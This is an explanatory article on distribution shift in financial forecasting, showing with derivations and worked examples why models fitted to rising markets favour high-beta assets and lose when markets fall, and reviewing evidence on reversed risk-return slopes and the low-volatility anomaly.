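# Why models fitted to one market period fail in the next: distribution shift and reversed risk-return trade-offs in financial forecasting

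## Returns, risk and testing a model on later data

Investors use statistical models to forecast the returns on shares, bonds and other assets from past data. The forecasts are useful only to the extent that the future resembles the period the model was fitted to. Distribution shift means that later data follow a different statistical pattern from the data used to build the model. For example, a model fitted to years in which risky shares did well tends to recommend risky shares, and an investor who follows it loses more than most if the market then falls.

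High-risk shares in the S&P 500, the standard index of large American companies, outperformed low-risk ones over 2020 and 2021 but lagged them in 2022. The S&P 500 High Beta index holds the 100 members that respond most strongly to movements of the whole market, and the Low Volatility index holds those whose prices fluctuate least. The annualized returns in S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Dashboard* (2024) imply that High Beta gained about 78% over 2020 and 2021 together, against about 23% for Low Volatility. A model fitted to those two years, with some measure of risk among its inputs, would have ranked the riskiest shares first. In 2022 the S&P 500 lost 18.1% and Low Volatility lost 4.6%. The same company's Indexology Blog (2023) listed Low Volatility's lead over High Beta that year among several reversals of multi-year trends.

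Trained trading systems have failed in the same way. *Exploratory Mean-Variance with Jumps* (2025) describes a system that divides money between the S&P 500 and a safe asset. After training on 2012–2021, when the market mostly rose, it stayed in shares as the market fell in 2022, which the paper attributes to misleading training data. The paper also blames the 2022 fall on the outbreak of COVID, but the outbreak and the crash that came with it were in 2020, inside the training data. That one short crash was evidently not enough to make the system cautious. *Factor Representation and Decision Making in Stock Markets Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports failures in both directions. During the financial crisis, a trading agent trained in the rising market of early 2006 did worse than simply holding shares. Another agent, trained during the crisis, held too few shares and fell behind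 when the market rose in late 2010.

The market has turned again more recently. A fund tracking the High Beta index had returned 29.4% in 2025 by December 2, against 17.3% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, according to *High-Beta Risk Remains Top-Performing Equity Factor in 2025* (2025). Between October 1 and mid-November 2026, utilities, healthcare companies and makers of household staples gained 13% on average while the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index lost 13%, according to Morgan Stanley figures reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley flags the biggest defensive rotation in U.S. equities* (2026). Industry is a rougher way to sort shares by risk than beta, but these figures still show safer shares outperforming riskier ones.

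### Measures of return and risk

The share market's excess return is its return minus that of a safe asset, usually Treasury bills, over the same period. If the market returns 10% in a year when Treasury bills pay 4%, its excess return is 6%.

Volatility is the standard deviation of an asset's returns, usually stated per year. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, the High Beta index had a volatility of 24.6% and the Low Volatility index 11.6% over the 15 years to the end of 2024. High Beta returned 12.7% a year and Low Volatility 11.2%, so investors in the riskier index earned an extra 1.5 percentage points a year for about twice the volatility.

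Beta measures only the part of an asset's movement that goes with the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 moves by 1.5% on average when the market moves by 1%. Beta is the covariance of the share's return with the market's return, divided by the variance of the market's return. A share can be very volatile and still have a low beta if its swings have little to do with the market's.

The risk premium is the extra return that investors expect for bearing a risk. Nobody observes it directly. If investors expect shares to beat Treasury bills by 6% a year, the premium is 6%, even in a year when shares lose a fifth of their value. The capital asset pricing model, a theory from the 1960s, ties this premium to beta:

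$$E[R_i] - R_f = \beta_i \,(E[R_m] - R_f)$$

Here $R_i$ is the return on asset $i$, $R_m$ is the return on the market, $R_f$ is the risk-free return, and $E$ denotes an expected value. If the market premium is 6%, a share with a beta of 1.5 should have an expected excess return of 9%, and a share with a beta of 0.5 should have an expected excess return of 3%.

The risk-return slope is the extra return per unit of risk across assets in a given period. If both shares earn exactly what investors expected, the slope is 6 percentage points per unit of beta. If the market's excess return is −20% the next year, the high-beta share will lose about 30% relative to Treasury bills and the low-beta share about 10%, so the slope reverses to −20 points. A reversed slope in a falling market does not refute the theory, because the theory concerns expected returns and this slope is calculated from realized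 ones. However, researchers have also found longer periods in which the slope was negative. Practitioners chart the same relationship. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Dashboard* (2021) plots the three-month returns of its indices against their betas over the previous year and adds a line of best fit.

A portfolio's Sharpe ratio is its average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return, so a 6% excess return with 20% volatility gives 0.3. Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its previous peak. Ro (2026), in *Dear Diary, November 2026 has been brutal*, put the S&P 500's drawdown at 11.6% from its high of October 6, most of it from a single week's fall of 8.6%. The index fell much further in 2000–2010. For that decade, *Mean–Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a return of −2.6% a year, a volatility of 22.2%, a Sharpe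 ratio of −0.118 and a largest drawdown of 56.8%. That Sharpe ratio is the return divided by the volatility, apparently with no safe return subtracted. After a drawdown of 56.8%, a portfolio must gain about 131% to get back to its peak.

### From forecasts to portfolios

A return-forecasting model uses predictors, which are facts known at the time of the forecast, to estimate the return over the next day, month or year. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, define the task as estimating the conditional mean E[y|x], the average return y given predictors x. The standard way to fit the model is to choose the parameters that minimize its squared errors on past data. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, found the same dominant predictors whichever method they used: versions of momentum (a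 share's recent return), liquidity (how easily investors can trade it) and volatility. If volatility is among the predictors, a model fitted to a decade in which volatile shares earned more can learn that relationship directly.

Investors then turn the forecasts into portfolio weights, the shares of their money in each asset. The crudest rule is to rank assets by forecast and buy those at the top. Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, study a strategy that uses the forecast itself as the size of the position, so that the strategy's return is the forecast times the return that follows. A more careful rule weighs the forecast against risk. For one risky asset, an investor who trades off mean against variance puts in the fraction

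$$w = \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\gamma \sigma^2}$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the forecast excess return, $\sigma$ the volatility and $\gamma$ the investor's aversion to risk. With $\gamma = 3$ and a volatility of 20%, a forecast of 6% puts half the money in shares, and a forecast of 12% puts in all of it. A model that has overestimated the reward for risk by a factor of two thus doubles the investor's exposure.

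This rule can appear to work very well while the market rises. *Smart Predict–then–Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) compares forecasting first and optimizing afterwards with several alternatives. In the rising market of 2024, this two-step procedure earned more than versions that penalized trading or guarded against forecast errors. The paper suggests that a substantial part of the profit came from strong exposure to the rising market, which an investor could have had without any forecasts.

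### Training, validation and test data

Forecasters split historical data chronologically into training, validation and test periods to find out whether a model has learned anything that lasts. They fit the model's parameters on the training data and use the validation data to choose between models or settings. How they make that choice matters a good deal when markets change. They use the test period only for the final evaluation, and results from it are called "out of sample". For example, *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) fits a monthly regression on data from January 1996 to December 2005 and makes its first forecast for January 2006. Forecasters usually refit the model as they move forward, using either all the data so far (an expanding window) or the most recent period of a fixed length (a rolling window).

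A clean test period protects against a model that has memorized its training data, but the period itself may be unrepresentative. Coqueret and Laguerre ran one market-timing strategy over different 15-year periods and found an average monthly return of about 0.5% in 1975–1989 and about 7% in 2005–2019, against 4% over the full sample. Someone who tested it only on the later period would have badly overestimated its average return.

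The usual score for the forecasts themselves is the out-of-sample R-squared:

$$R^2_{OOS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - b_t)^2}$$

The sums run over the test period. Here $y_t$ is the realized excess return, $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's forecast, and $b_t$ is a simple benchmark forecast. A score of 0.01 means that the model's total squared error is 1% smaller than the benchmark's. A negative score means that the benchmark's forecasts were more accurate than the model's.

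*Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) notes that the benchmark is customarily zero for individual shares and the historical mean for the market index. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) uses zero because a single share's past average is very noisy. It also computes the score separately for each of 23 test years before averaging, so that a few turbulent years with huge squared returns don't decide the result. Definitions of the historical mean vary. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* averages all returns up to the forecast date, while *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) averages only those in a rolling window.

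The choice of benchmark matters for any model suspected of having learned only that riskier investments earn higher returns on average. If monthly excess returns average 0.7% with a standard deviation of 5%, a model that forecasts 0.7% every month scores about 0.019 against a forecast of zero, but zero against the mean. Capponi and colleagues use the zero forecast for their main results on American industry portfolios, where their method scores 0.049 over 1990–2016 and 0.027 in the recession of 1990. They also compute scores against the mean of the test returns. Nobody could have known that mean in advance, and it is a harder benchmark than any constant forecast an investor could have made at the time.

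Even good forecasts of monthly returns have a small R-squared. If volatility is 16% a year, the monthly standard deviation is about 4.6%. If the true expected return varied from month to month with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, which is a lot, a perfect forecast of it would have an R-squared of only about 0.012. The rest of the variation in returns comes from news that has not happened yet. Competition also keeps the R-squared low, since investors who see a high return coming buy early and push up the price. Many predictors do worse. Among the classic predictors that *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) tests, only the ratio of dividends to prices robustly beats the historical mean out of sample.

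*Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) cites a 2008 result of Campbell and Thompson that at short horizons a slight rise in R-squared can bring investors large benefits. If S is the Sharpe ratio without a forecast, an investor who sizes each position according to a correct forecast raises the average squared Sharpe ratio from S² to (S² + R²)/(1 − R²). With a monthly S of 0.10 and an R-squared of 0.01, the squared ratio roughly doubles, so the ratio itself rises from 0.10 to about 0.14. This assumes that the relation behind the forecast still holds when the investor trades on it.

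### How the distribution can shift

Probability theory splits the joint distribution of predictors and returns into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(y|x)\,P(x)$$

P(x) describes how often each set of predictor values occurs, and P(y|x) is the distribution of returns for a given set of values. Either distribution can change while the other stays the same.

In a covariate shift, only P(x) changes. For example, a model might be trained in calm years, when a volatility index stayed between 10 and 20, and then used in a panic, when the index is at 40. The relation between volatility and later returns may be unchanged, but the training data included no volatility that high, so the model has to extrapolate. A model of the right form will still give reasonable forecasts, but a flexible one that fitted the calm range closely may give absurd forecasts outside it.

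In a conditional shift, also called concept drift or posterior drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same predictor values now go with different returns. *Data-Driven Merton's Strategies via Policy Randomization* (2023) offers a plausible example. One of its strategies used parameters estimated on 1990–1999, when the reward for holding shares was positive, and kept holding them into the falling market of the early 2000s, which the paper describes as characteristically different. More data from the 1990s would not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of a relation that no longer held. The example is plausible rather than certain because a few years of losses can also come from bad luck when P(y|x) has not changed.

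*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) compares returns in a 2021–2025 test period with those in its training data, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For three groups of assets, the test rejects at the 5% level the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. This is good evidence of a shift, but returns alone cannot show whether P(x) or P(y|x) changed, because a change in either would produce this result.

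The usefulness of old data also depends on whether the old conditions can return. A regime is a stretch of time in which the distribution of returns is roughly stable and differs from that of other stretches. Regimes may recur, as recessions do. A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters that govern returns, with no presumption that the old values will return. Capponi and colleagues mention that risk premiums vary over the business cycle, which is an example of regimes, and that the returns to a predictor decline after it becomes widely known. That decline looks more like a break, since investors are unlikely to forget the predictor. A forecaster facing a new recession has good reason to keep data from old recessions, even very old ones, but after a break, earlier data are mostly misleading. In the first months of a change, it can be impossible to tell a new regime from a break.

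## How a model learns to favour risky assets and loses when markets fall

A model can fail in this way without overfitting. Even an ordinary regression on a large, clean dataset will do so, because the risk-return slope over any period almost equals the market's average excess return over that period. If the market rose, the fitted model predicts higher returns for riskier assets.

### Why the slope follows the market

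Suppose that asset $i$'s excess return in month $t$ is its beta times the market's excess return $m_t$, plus noise that belongs to that asset alone:

$$r_{i,t} = \beta_i m_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Taking averages over the training window gives $\bar r_i = \beta_i \bar m + \bar\varepsilon_i$. A regression of these average returns on beta then has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\beta_i, \bar r_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta_i)} = \bar m + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\beta_i, \bar\varepsilon_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

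where the covariances and variances run across assets. The last term is small if there are many assets and their noise has nothing to do with beta. Take 500 shares whose betas have a standard deviation of 0.4 and whose own noise has a volatility of 30% a year. Over five years, the last term has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the market beat Treasury bills by 12% a year, the estimated slope will nearly always fall between 9 and 15.

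Latmiral (2018) also notes in *Explanatory Power of Stocks Correlations* that, across shares, the correlation between beta and average return has the same sign as the market's average return. In a sample of 100 members of the S&P 500, the more volatile shares did worse in the crisis year from April 2008 and better in the calm year from June 2016.

Real shares earn some average return unrelated to the market, which the derivation leaves out. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, notes that early tests of the capital asset pricing model found departures mainly among shares with very high or very low betas. A stable departure shifts the slope by a fixed amount, but the slope still moves one for one with $\bar m$.

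The regression therefore estimates what the market happened to return, which can be far from the risk premium. Adding more shares makes the estimate of $\bar m$ more precise but does not improve the estimate of the premium. A dataset of 500 shares over 60 months has 30,000 rows but only 60 market returns. More flexible methods, such as decision trees and neural networks, have the same problem. When trained to minimize squared error, they also estimate the average return at each level of beta, which in the training data is $\beta \bar m$.

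Three assets with betas of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and no noise in their returns illustrate the failure. In the training window the market's excess return is +12% a year, so the assets earn 6%, 12% and 18%. The model fits these returns exactly and forecasts 12% per unit of beta. In the test period the market's excess return is −20%, and the assets earn −10%, −20% and −30%. The forecasts were too high by 16, 32 and 48 points, and the asset forecast to earn the most lost the most, while the one forecast to earn the least lost the least.

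The model's out-of-sample R-squared is −1.56 against a forecast of zero, but only about −0.10 against a forecast of the 12% training mean for every asset, because that benchmark was nearly as wrong as the model. R-squared can therefore be only slightly negative even when the relationship between risk and return has completely reversed.

### How the portfolio rule enlarges the loss

The investor's loss depends on how they turn the forecasts into holdings. The table gives excess returns for several portfolios of the three assets, again without noise.

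| Portfolio | Beta | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of A, B and C | 1.0 | 12% | −20% |
| C alone | 1.5 | 18% | −30% |
| C, with borrowed money doubling the position | 3.0 | 36% | −60% |
| C held, an equal amount of A sold short | 1.0 | 12% | −20% |

An investor who ranks the assets and buys the best one holds only C, and loses 1.5 times as much as one who ignored the model. Maximizing the forecast return produces the same portfolio. A portfolio's forecast return is a weighted average of its assets' forecasts, so without a penalty or a limit on position size, it is always highest when everything is in the asset with the highest forecast. If the rules allow borrowing, the investor maximizes the forecast return by borrowing as much as possible to buy more C. A position in C worth 3.3 times the investor's capital loses all of that capital in the test period.

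Selling A short is a weak hedge even though the investor holds equal amounts on both sides, because the two positions have different betas and the pair still has a beta of 1.0. Researchers often judge a forecasting model by this kind of portfolio, buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and selling short the tenth with the lowest.

Ranking also discards the size of the estimated slope. A model that estimates a slope of 1 point per unit of beta ranks C first, just as it would with a slope of 12. A rule that sizes positions by the forecast would hold very little when the slope is 1. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) compares models trained directly to rank shares with models trained by ordinary regression. Its own ranking method earned the highest average return, 2.22% a month, and the highest Sharpe ratio of the six methods tested, but it also had higher volatility and a larger maximum drawdown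 than the regressions. These results are consistent with a ranking model taking on more risk that paid off in the test period, but they don't show whether the extra risk was market risk.

Statistical significance offers little protection when the relation between beta and returns changes from one period to the next. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) studies a fund manager who buys the shares with the highest forecasts, and a more careful one who considers only shares whose forecasts are significantly above zero. The second manager's filter guards against noise in the estimates. But with the 500 shares described above, a slope of 12 points with a standard error of 1.5 is highly significant, so the high-beta shares would pass easily even if the relation were about to reverse.

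### What a volatility penalty changes

The rule that trades off mean against variance puts a penalty on risk. Applied to the choice of a portfolio's beta $b$, and still ignoring the assets' own noise, it gives

$$b = \frac{\hat m}{\gamma \sigma_m^2}$$

where $\hat m$ is the estimated slope, $\sigma_m$ is the market's volatility, here 16%, and $\gamma$ is again the investor's aversion to risk. With $\hat m$ = 12% and $\gamma$ = 3, the formula gives a beta of 1.56. That is more than any of the three assets has, so an investor who cannot borrow still puts everything in C. With $\gamma$ = 6 the beta falls to 0.78 and the test-period loss to 15.6%, about half the loss on C.

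The penalty reduces the portfolio's market exposure but does not correct the estimated slope. If that slope is positive, the portfolio's beta stays positive however large $\gamma$ is. The penalty also does not favour safe assets in themselves. If borrowing is allowed, an investor with $\gamma$ = 3 can reach a beta of 1.56 by holding 3.1 times their capital in A, and will lose 31% in the test period, slightly more than an investor who owned C outright.

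The penalty also depends on a volatility estimate, which may come from the same calm years as the slope. Merton estimated that the variance of the American market in the four years from July 1930 was 4.7 times that of the previous four years. A penalty based on the earlier figure would have been much too small.

Choosing assets by Sharpe ratio gives a similar result. Without noise, all three assets have a ratio of 0.75 in training, so they tie. If each asset also has its own noise with 20% volatility, the ratios become 0.28, 0.47 and 0.58, and C is chosen again because its market return is larger relative to the same amount of noise.

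Designers of trading systems have tried more elaborate penalties. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) trains a trading agent on a weighted sum that can be written as

$$R = w_1\,252\mu + w_3\,\frac{252\mu}{\beta} - w_2\,\sigma_{\text{down}} + w_4\,\frac{\mu-\mu_b}{\beta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average daily return, 252 is the number of trading days in a year, $\sigma_{\text{down}}$ is the volatility of losses only, and $\mu_b$ is the return of a benchmark. After a rising market, plain return favours C. Return divided by beta is 12% for all three assets, so it favours none. If the benchmark is the market, the bonus for beating it is −12 points a year for A, zero for B and +4 for C. Only the penalty for downside volatility favours A, and it is small in a window with few falls. Whether the agent ends up in C depends on the weights on these terms.

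*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) goes further by penalizing correlation with the market index itself, while also rewarding excess return per unit of volatility. In the example, a portfolio with three dollars of A for every dollar of C sold short would have no exposure to the market. It would earn nothing in either period, because the market is the three assets' only source of return. A correlation penalty therefore prevents this loss, but it also removes the risk premium, so the model has to profit from some other pattern.

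### Other variables that stand in for risk

Removing beta and volatility from the inputs does not solve the problem either. Suppose another characteristic $z$, such as company size, is related to beta by $\beta_i = a + b z_i + u_i$, where $u_i$ is unrelated to $z_i$. Substituting this into the equation for average returns gives a coefficient on $z$ of $b\bar m$. If each step down in size goes with an extra 0.1 of beta, the model learns from the training window that each step adds 1.2 points of return, but in the test period each step subtracts 2 points.

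In *Characteristics Are Covariances*, Kelly, Pruitt and Su (2018) studied more than 12,000 American shares from 1962 to 2014. They extracted common factors, or sources of return that affect many shares, and let each share's exposure to them depend on 36 company characteristics. Eight characteristics were significant, mainly measures of size, recent price movements and market beta, and a model using only those eight fitted almost as well as the full one. Once the model had at least two factors, the characteristics explained little of average returns beyond their effect on exposure. If that is right, a model that forecasts returns from these characteristics is largely a model of each share's exposure to common factors.

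The list of stand-ins may be longer. *Inferential Theory for Pricing Errors with Latent Factors and Firm Characteristics* (2025) finds that 30 of 36 characteristics significantly affect exposures when the model has ten factors. These include value measures such as the ratio of book value to market price, which Kelly and colleagues did not find significant. Both papers find size significant.

A company's sector can also reveal its risk. NYU Stern's *Total Betas by Sector (for computing private company costs of equity)* (2026) lists an average beta of 1.46 for American car and truck makers, 1.19 for airlines and 0.94 for clothing companies. In a market rising 12% a year, a model trained only on sector labels learns that car makers earn about 6 points a year more than clothing companies. When the market falls 20%, car makers earn about 10 points less.

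Recent gains are a less stable stand-in, because their relation to beta depends on what the market has just done. A regression of beta on past return has the slope

$$\frac{\bar m\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta_i)}{\bar m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar\varepsilon_i)}$$

which is positive after a rise and negative after a fall. Under the earlier assumptions about the 500 shares, with an average beta of 1 and normal distributions, the tenth of shares with the highest returns in a year when the market gained 12% would have an average beta of about 1.11. After a year in which it lost 40%, the top tenth would have an average beta of about 0.67 and the bottom tenth about 1.33.

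*Momentum Crashes* (Daniel and Moskowitz, 2014) found that after major market declines, the beta of the worst past performers could rise above 3, while that of the best fell below 0.5. Buying past winners and selling past losers then amounts to a large bet against the market. When the market rebounded between March and May 2009, the past losers rose 163% and the past winners 8%. The strategy failed in the same way as a model that favours risky assets before a fall, but in the opposite direction, because it had come to favour safe shares just before risky ones rose sharply.

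The effect of recent gains also shows that a conditional shift can occur while the reward for beta stays the same. Suppose the market's expected return is always 6%. Last year's top-performing shares still have above-average expected returns if the market did well last year, and below-average ones if it crashed. A model trained only on years that followed good ones cannot learn the second relation.

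### When coefficients change direction

Real models use many predictors, some of which may keep working while others reverse. Coqueret and Laguerre give a general result for this case, using their strategy of taking a market position equal to the forecast. Let $b_{\text{train}}$ be the list of true coefficients linking the predictors to returns in the training period, and $b_{\text{test}}$ the list for the test period. If the model has enough data to learn $b_{\text{train}}$ exactly, its position is $x'b_{\text{train}}$, where $x$ is the list of predictor values, and the predictable part of the market's return is $x'b_{\text{test}}$. When the predictors are independent with mean zero and unit variance, the average product of the two is the inner product of $b_{\text{train}}$ and $b_{\text{test}}$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

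Coqueret and Laguerre prove that with limited data the expected return becomes

$$E[\text{strategy return}] = f \times \langle b_{\text{train}}, b_{\text{test}}\rangle$$

where $f$ lies between 0 and 1. It depends on the number of predictors per observation and on the strength of the ridge penalty, a term in the fitting procedure that pulls coefficients towards zero.

If two predictors have coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4 in both training and test periods, the inner product of the training and test coefficients is 0.25. If the test coefficients are instead 0.4 and −0.3, the inner product is zero. The predictors are as informative as before, but a strategy based on the training coefficients earns nothing on average. If both coefficients change sign, the inner product is −0.25 and the strategy loses as much as it would have earned had nothing changed. The strategy can lose even when one predictor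 still works. With test coefficients of 0.3 and −0.4, for example, the inner product is −0.07.

The three-asset example has the same structure, although it concerns a choice among assets at one time. If the investor puts 6%, 12% and 18% of their capital in A, B and C, matching the forecasts, the portfolio earns 5.04% in training and loses 8.4% in the test period. The ratio of the test return to the training return is −20 to 12, the same as the ratio of the slopes.

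The theorem assumes that returns are linear in the predictors, and that the predictors are independent, have equal variance and do not have extremely fat-tailed distributions. It holds in the limit as the number of predictors and the number of observations grow in proportion. Actual predictors such as volatility and recent returns are correlated, and the simple formula then fails. Coqueret and Laguerre derive a more general formula for correlated predictors but concede that it is impossible to interpret. They defend the simple case partly by arguing that the random transformations they apply make the predictors behave as if they were independent.

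They checked the formula by simulation, with 300 independent, normally distributed features and 100 observations. The model used all the features in some runs and a subset in others. The training coefficients were all equal, and the test coefficients were these multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The average strategy return over 100,000 random draws rose linearly with the inner product, as the theorem predicts. The simulations weakened the relation between predictors and returns but never reversed it, and the inner product stayed positive, so the claim about losses after a reversal rests on the proof.

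The proof also shows that a stronger ridge penalty brings the expected return closer to zero, which reduces gains when the coefficients still point the same way and reduces losses when they have reversed. Much like the volatility penalty, it makes the bet smaller without changing its direction. Coqueret and Laguerre also find that drift hurts the Sharpe ratio most when the predictors are already weak, as they usually are for market returns.

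### Telling a shift from bad luck

A strategy that earned money in training and lost it afterwards looks like a victim of a changed market. It may only have been unlucky. Suppose that the risk premium is 6% a year and never changes, that volatility is 16%, and that returns are independent from year to year and roughly normal. The standard error of a five-year average is then

$$\frac{16\%}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 7.2\%$$

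The five-year average is negative when it falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the premium, which happens about 20% of the time. Even if nothing in the market changes, about 16% of pairs of adjacent five-year windows (0.80 × 0.20) will therefore have a positive average in the training period and a negative average, and so a reversed slope, in the test period.

Historical data give similar figures. *Volatility* (Davis, 2018) summarizes simulations from *Volatility Lessons* (Fama and French, 2018), which use American returns from 1963 to 2016. The average premium was 0.51% a month with a standard deviation of 4.42%, or about 6% and 15% a year. The premium was negative in 23.4% of simulated five-year periods and 15.6% of ten-year periods. The five-year figure is a little above 20%, probably because it refers to compounded returns, which volatility reduces. *The Volatility Of Premiums*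 (Swedroe, 2014) reports that the premium was negative in four of the 17 separate five-year periods from 1927, or 24%, although 17 periods are too few to estimate a probability precisely.

Suppose the true premium changes from +6% in one five-year window to −6% in the next, enough to turn a sensible investment into a bad one. The expected difference between the two averages is 12 points, but its standard error is 7.2% × √2, or 10.1 points. The difference is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors, and a conventional test at the 5% level would detect it about 22% of the time. Each window would have to be about 14 years long for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

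Daily data would not help. Merton shows that the variance of the estimated mean return is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{h}$$

where $h$ is the length of the period in years. The number of observations within the period does not appear. The reason is that the sum of the logarithmic returns over a period depends only on the prices at its start and end (with dividends added in), and the prices in between cancel out. With volatility at 16%, an investor needs 64 years of data to bring the standard error down to 2 points, and the premium has to stay constant all that time. Volatility itself is much easier to estimate: Merton calculates that annual data give a standard error for the variance about 19 times as large as daily data do. An investor can therefore notice within weeks that the market has become more volatile, and still not know after ten years whether the premium has changed.

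Using more shares doesn't help either, and a forecaster who relies on them can find a regime change where there is none. Suppose the 12% in the three-asset example was a five-year average and the −20% came in a single year. With the 500 shares described earlier, the standard error of the slope across shares is about 1.5 points for the five years and 3.4 points for the one year, so the slope appears to have changed by 8.7 standard errors. But those standard errors measure only how precisely the shares reveal the market's realized return. They leave out the market's own volatility, and including it reduces the change to 1.8 standard errors. If the premium is constant at 6%, a year of −20% or worse still occurs about once in 19 years.

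*The Performance of Characteristic Sorted Portfolios* examines portfolios that investors form by ranking shares on company characteristics, and allows the portfolios' expected returns to drift persistently over time. Plausible amounts of drift often double the standard error of the estimated long-run average return.

A single reversal is some evidence that the premium has changed. A negative five-year average has a probability of about 20% if the premium is +6% and about 80% if it is −6%, so observing one multiplies the odds of a change by four. An investor who thought a change had a 10% chance should now raise that to about 31%. The investor's best estimate of the premium then falls from 4.8% to 2.3%, which justifies holding fewer risky assets but not betting against them.

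The loss on C is 30% whether or not the premium has changed, but the change matters for what the investor does next. Moving from C to A gives up 6 points of expected return a year if the premium is still 6%, and gains 6 points a year if it is now −6%.

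## Evidence that riskier assets sometimes earn less

A negative risk-return slope can arise in two ways. The market may fall, and high-beta shares then lose more than others even though investors expected them to earn more. Or the riskier shares may have had lower expected returns because investors paid too much for them. A model can learn to anticipate a reversal in expected returns if something observable comes before it, but a reversal caused only by a falling market is no easier to forecast than the fall itself.

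### Reversals when the market falls

By the early 1990s several studies had found no relation between beta and returns in American shares. Pettengill, Sundaram and Mathur (1995), in *The Conditional Relation between Beta and Returns*, blamed the design of the tests. The tests used realized returns, so pooling all months averaged the positive slopes of rising markets with the negative slopes of falling ones. Pettengill and colleagues therefore estimated two slopes on data from 1936 to 1990:

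$$R_{i,t} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_{\text{up}}\,\delta_t\,\beta_i + \gamma_{\text{down}}\,(1-\delta_t)\,\beta_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is 1 in months when the market's excess return is positive and 0 otherwise. The up-market slope was significantly positive and the down-market slope significantly negative, in the whole sample and in its subperiods.

Ang, Chen and Xing (2006) point out in a footnote to *Downside Risk* that a split of this kind naturally produces a positive premium in one half and a negative premium in the other. The slope follows the market's excess return, so sorting months by the sign of that return also sorts them by the sign of the slope.

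A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. *The non-linear trade-off between return and risk* (Cotter and Salvador, 2014) reports that the American market's monthly excess return averaged 0.567% between March 1953 and June 2013, with a standard deviation of 4.21%. If every month's return came from one normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the market would average about +3.6% in its up months and −3.2% in its down months, so the two slopes would be about the same size. Over the sample's 724 months, each average would have a standard error below 0.14 percentage points, so both slopes would appear highly significant even though the distribution of returns never changed.

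Replications therefore add less evidence than their number suggests. Alkhazali (2019), in *Conditional Beta*, lists confirmations from Britain, Switzerland, Hong Kong, Turkey and many other countries, and repeats the test on 12 stock markets in the Middle East and North Africa. It uses national indices instead of individual shares and measures their betas against the world market. The slope of return against beta was flat over all months combined, positive in up months and negative in down months.

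The test is still useful to someone deploying a model, because the betas come from earlier data than the returns. Alkhazali estimated the betas for 2012 from 2005–2011, those for 2013 from 2006–2012, and so on. If past betas had carried no information about the future, both slopes would have been near zero. The steep negative slope in down months shows that past betas ranked the assets by how far they fell. An investor cannot know whether next month will be a down month, but can estimate fairly well how much more a high-beta portfolio will lose if it is.

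The split does not determine the relative sizes of the two slopes, so comparing them can also be informative. Alkhazali found roughly symmetrical slopes. Of the earlier studies Alkhazali reviews, one of Hong Kong found a steeper slope in down markets than in up markets, which may only mean that the falls were larger than the rises. Another, of New Zealand, found a negative slope in down markets and a flat one in up markets, so holders of high-beta shares took the extra losses without the extra gains.

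Ang and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting beta instead of the sample. They calculate a share's downside beta only from days when the market's return is below its average, then compare average returns over all days. Shares with high downside betas earned about 6% a year more than their other characteristics would predict. Most of that evidence relates returns to betas measured over the same period. Past downside betas also predicted the following month's returns for most of the market, but not for the most volatile shares, whose betas are hard to forecast. The correlation between those shares' betas in one year and the next is only 17%, compared with 44% for a typical share.

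Investors can lose money in a recovery if they use a model that assumes a reversal in past returns will last. Latmiral also compared each share's volatility during the 2008–2009 crisis year with its return over the following year. The shares that had been most volatile, and had done worst in the crisis, tended to do best afterwards, so an investor relying on a model fitted only to the crisis year would have avoided them.

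### The low-volatility anomaly

Evidence about expected returns has to come from long samples, in which luck partly averages out, or from conditions that investors could observe beforehand. The early tests of the capital asset pricing model used long samples to measure alpha, which is an asset's average excess return minus its beta times the market's average excess return. Subtracting beta times the market's realized excess return removes most of the luck that makes the slope of average return against beta hard to estimate.

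Black, Jensen and Scholes found in 1972 that high-beta portfolios had negative alphas and low-beta portfolios had positive ones (Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2016, *Does It Pay to Bet Against Beta?*). Later work extended the finding to 1926–2012. However, a negative alpha does not mean that riskier shares earned less. Suppose the market's premium is 6%, a share with a beta of 0.5 earns 5% above Treasury bills and one with a beta of 1.5 earns 7%. Their alphas are +2% and −2%, yet the riskier share earns more. Haugen and Heins went further, concluding in 1972 from American data beginning in 1926 that less volatile portfolios had earned higher average returns. Researchers call such patterns the low-volatility anomaly, or the beta anomaly when they measure risk by beta.

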